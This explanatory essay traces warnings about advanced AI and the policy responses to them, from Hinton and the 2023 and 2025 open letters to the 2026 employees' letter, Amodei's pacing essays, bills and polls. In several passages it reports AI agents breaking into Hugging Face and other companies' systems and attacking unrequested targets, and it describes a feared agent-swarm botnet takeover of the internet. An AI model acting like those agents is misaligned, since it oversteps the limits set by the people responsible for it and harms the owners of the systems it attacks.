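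Geoffrey Hinton had little to gain commercially from his warnings, since he gave up his job at 75 to speak freely. But he suggested almost nothing for governments to do. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped, and he admitted that he had no solution. He later suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research.

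The Center for AI Safety, another campaigning nonprofit, published the second open letter at the end of May. It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed. The letter proposed no policies, so people who disagreed on nearly every policy question could sign it.

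Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a major speech that September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI safety summit about a week after the statement appeared, but his government was already interested in the subject. It had announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a few days before the statement. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify.

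### From a priority to a prohibition

The October 2025 statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, came closer to Joy's relinquishment than either 2023 letter. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. No single commercial interest easily explains such broad support.

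The prohibition was narrower than Joy's proposal because it covered one kind of system and could be lifted. It was written as a conditional rule, but its conditions were vague. The statement did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public buy-in, or who would decide whether the conditions had been met. It also gave no way for an official to recognise superintelligence early enough to stop its development.

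By November 2026, members of Congress had tried to answer some of these questions with legislation. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee.

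The bills use the EU's threshold, which many publicly available models had already passed, so they would restrict many ordinary products along with the systems that worry their sponsors. The bills came after the statement, but also after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which probably persuaded politicians more.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signatories made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) names Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind among the signatories.

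The frontier lab employees worried that AI that does AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control it. In a request reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but they wanted the tools to exist before anyone had to decide whether to use them. McCarthy's argument left out this kind of preparation. The request was also much easier for a government to act on than Joy's essay, although the letter named no agency or budget.

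The technologists asked a government to act because no company wanted to slow down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get 2 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 2 if both slowed. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem if each can check that the other is obeying it. A promise to slow down that nobody can check would still leave each company better off racing.

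The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan links the two events, and the disclosure must have encouraged some people to sign. But the letter was about automated AI research, not escaping agents, and Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow such research. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people probably felt a general unease with several causes. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another.

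OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, so the letter was not a protest by employees against their managers. In its statement, which Mowshowitz also reproduced, OpenAI said it expected that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would have to slow it down.

Its wording spread quickly. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and urged them to work together. In July the companies' employees had asked the government to organise a slowdown, and now some of the legislators who knew most about the subject were asking the companies to do it. Each side had some of the powers needed, since companies control the training of models and governments can make an agreement binding and protect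 the companies from competition law.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI development because AI had begun to speed it up and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei had begun working on AI in 2014 and on its risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. When he wrote the warning, he ran one of the two leading AI companies, so he had better information than almost any outsider and a larger financial interest than anyone who had given such a warning before.

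His explanation for not asking sooner is closer to McCarthy's view than to Joy's. He thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Using them to study the dangers of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

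This is a good argument about technical research, but a weaker one about everything else that a slowdown requires. In 2023 people could have begun training evaluators, working out how competitors could lawfully agree to hold back, and discussing verification with China. None of that needed a 2026 model, and all of it was unfinished when Amodei asked for it. He knew that institutions are slow. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared them to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. That slowness is a reason to start early. Amodei did ask the US Senate for AI regulation in July 2023, though not for a pause.

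His September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to cooperate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that he was also pursuing voluntary standards because laws take time and AI was advancing very quickly.

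The most direct result was that Altman said he agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this didn't commit him to any particular policy. However, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That complaint had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

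Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, but he did not claim to have caused it. The July break-in had given the White House its own reasons to act. The accord also set no limit on speed, which was the new part of his proposal.

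The second essay, on 30 November, outlined legislation that went beyond the wait before new models help to improve later ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

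Congress was already working on the same subject. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties had also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help write bills, work for which Joy's readers had no one to turn to.

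### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others read about its present harms, and others about its benefits, before answering questions about how much the different risks worried them.

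The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Whatever they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, even if its members worry about both. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines shortly after people read them, rather than the effect of three years of coverage.

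The British summit of November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained that it had marginalised the people most affected by existing AI. President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, dealt with both dangerous models and discrimination. Policymakers can therefore work on both, though deciding a meeting's purpose early can exclude one of them.

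Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have also failed to produce sustained public action, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that try to influence opinion and policy, so they have practical experience but also an interest in the answer. The 2026 midterm elections fit their account. Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot and that about 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

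### Do warnings serve the companies?

An article in Flux asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who build AI are warning about it. One answer it suggests is that talking about a hypothetical threat is much easier for AI companies than dealing with the harm they already do. Other critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful, or an attempt to get rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

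These critics can find plenty of support in Anthropic's conduct. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, between Amodei's two essays, and Alberto mentions a reading of the first essay as a marketing ploy before the sale. In that essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending models that anyone can download, and that it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). Competition from downloadable and distilled models threatens Anthropic's income, whatever its effect on safety.

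Anthropic's own restraint was also milder than the law it proposed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, while Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day he announced the plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt the company. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* adds that Anthropic had released two new leading models earlier that month.

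There is also substantial evidence that Amodei's warnings are not merely self-interested. He was working on these risks before he had a company to promote. Anthropic delayed training its next model and let in outsiders who could embarrass it. A company that only wanted favourable rules would be unlikely to offer the government the power to block its own products. Critics charge that such laws crush small rivals. Amodei replies, as quoted by Lawfare, that the laws exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. Startups dispute that the exemption spares them the cost of complying.

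The objection applies much less to the earlier warnings. Hinton left his employer, and most of the 50,000 people who signed the 2025 statement had no AI company. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned before his shares had vested, in September 2026, to warn of the danger.

Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its call for everyone to slow down, because it would make the same call whether it believed in the danger or merely wanted a rest from competition. In the example of the two racing companies, slowing down together helps both and may also help the public, but the example leaves out startups and patients waiting for a medicine, who could lose. Officials learn more from what a company does alone, what it gives up by doing so, and whether anyone outside can check. Letting evaluators in is therefore stronger evidence than either essay, provided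 that they can publish what they find.

### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It then stayed almost level through two more years of warnings, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The 2023 rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, the two open letters and Hinton's resignation, and Pew's figures can't separate their effects. The question also doesn't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who are tired of customer service chatbots.

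In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner in the poll, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. The result did not particularly suit that aim, which makes it more believable. But Gallup did not specify any particular rule or mention any drawback of rules except slower development.

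The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the 2025 statement. In it, 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported the existing pace and lack of rules. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition that the poll appeared to support. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept the technology after good tests, and these two groups would want very different laws. However, Gallup asked a different question and found similarly low support for going ahead as fast as possible.

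None of these surveys covers the events of 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from that November in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two, so it's unclear how many voters were thinking of dangerous models and how many of their electricity bills.

### Asking people after a briefing

Most survey respondents have spent little time on AI policy, so researchers and governments have also given people some information before asking their views. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave about 3,600 American voters an online briefing on AI proposals, with expert-reviewed arguments for and against each. About four-fifths then favoured requiring AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions about people. Support was higher among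 Democrats, but about three-quarters of Republicans agreed.

These voters did not split the way readers did in Dan Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. The comparison is rough, because the Maryland team grouped people by party, not by values, and asked about specific rules. People may find it easier to agree on a test than on whether a technology is good. The team asked for voters' verdicts only after briefing them, so its figures don't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

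During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium gave people more time, bringing together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends with experts. They agreed on recommendations about how the EU should handle AI in areas such as work, education and health. Like the participants in the American nanotechnology forum, they had volunteered after being selected, so they were probably more interested in the subject than other residents.

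Neither exercise can show that people's views became better informed. To show that, the organisers would have had to test participants' knowledge before and after, and compare them with similar people who received no briefing. Both exercises also dealt mostly with existing uses of AI, so they are a poor guide to what people would say about a superintelligence ban after hearing both sides.

### Joy's later reputation

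Later writers mostly shared Joy's concerns but did not adopt his proposal to give up dangerous lines of research. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, took his fears seriously in *Our Final Century* (2003), but doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban on a line of research. In 2012 Rees helped found a centre at Cambridge University that studies such risks. Nick Bostrom had proposed in 2002 that protective technologies be sped up relative to dangerous ones instead. Joy moved some way towards that view when he began investing in defences against pandemics.

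Bill Gates came closest to repeating Joy's warning. In an August 2026 interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called AI a grave threat to jobs and human life, and said that dealing with the risks should be "the world's top priority". Like Joy, he had made his name in software rather than AI research. He also accused the technology industry of knowingly playing down the dangers, although Microsoft, which he co-founded, is a large investor in OpenAI. Unlike Joy, who had only forecasts to go on, Gates spoke a month after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

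Joy seems to have said little in public about AI policy since 2023. CSGE, a group for computer science entrepreneurs at Berkeley, hosted a talk by him on computing from 1975 to 2025. The announcement still describes him as the author of the *Wired* essay, and also as an investor in and unpaid adviser to Nodra.AI. In his abstract, Joy promises a history of software, hardware and algorithms, some thoughts on managing technology and climate change, and a look at the future of AI computing. He repeats the old joke that "it's hard to make predictions, especially about the future", but does not mention extinction or relinquishment.
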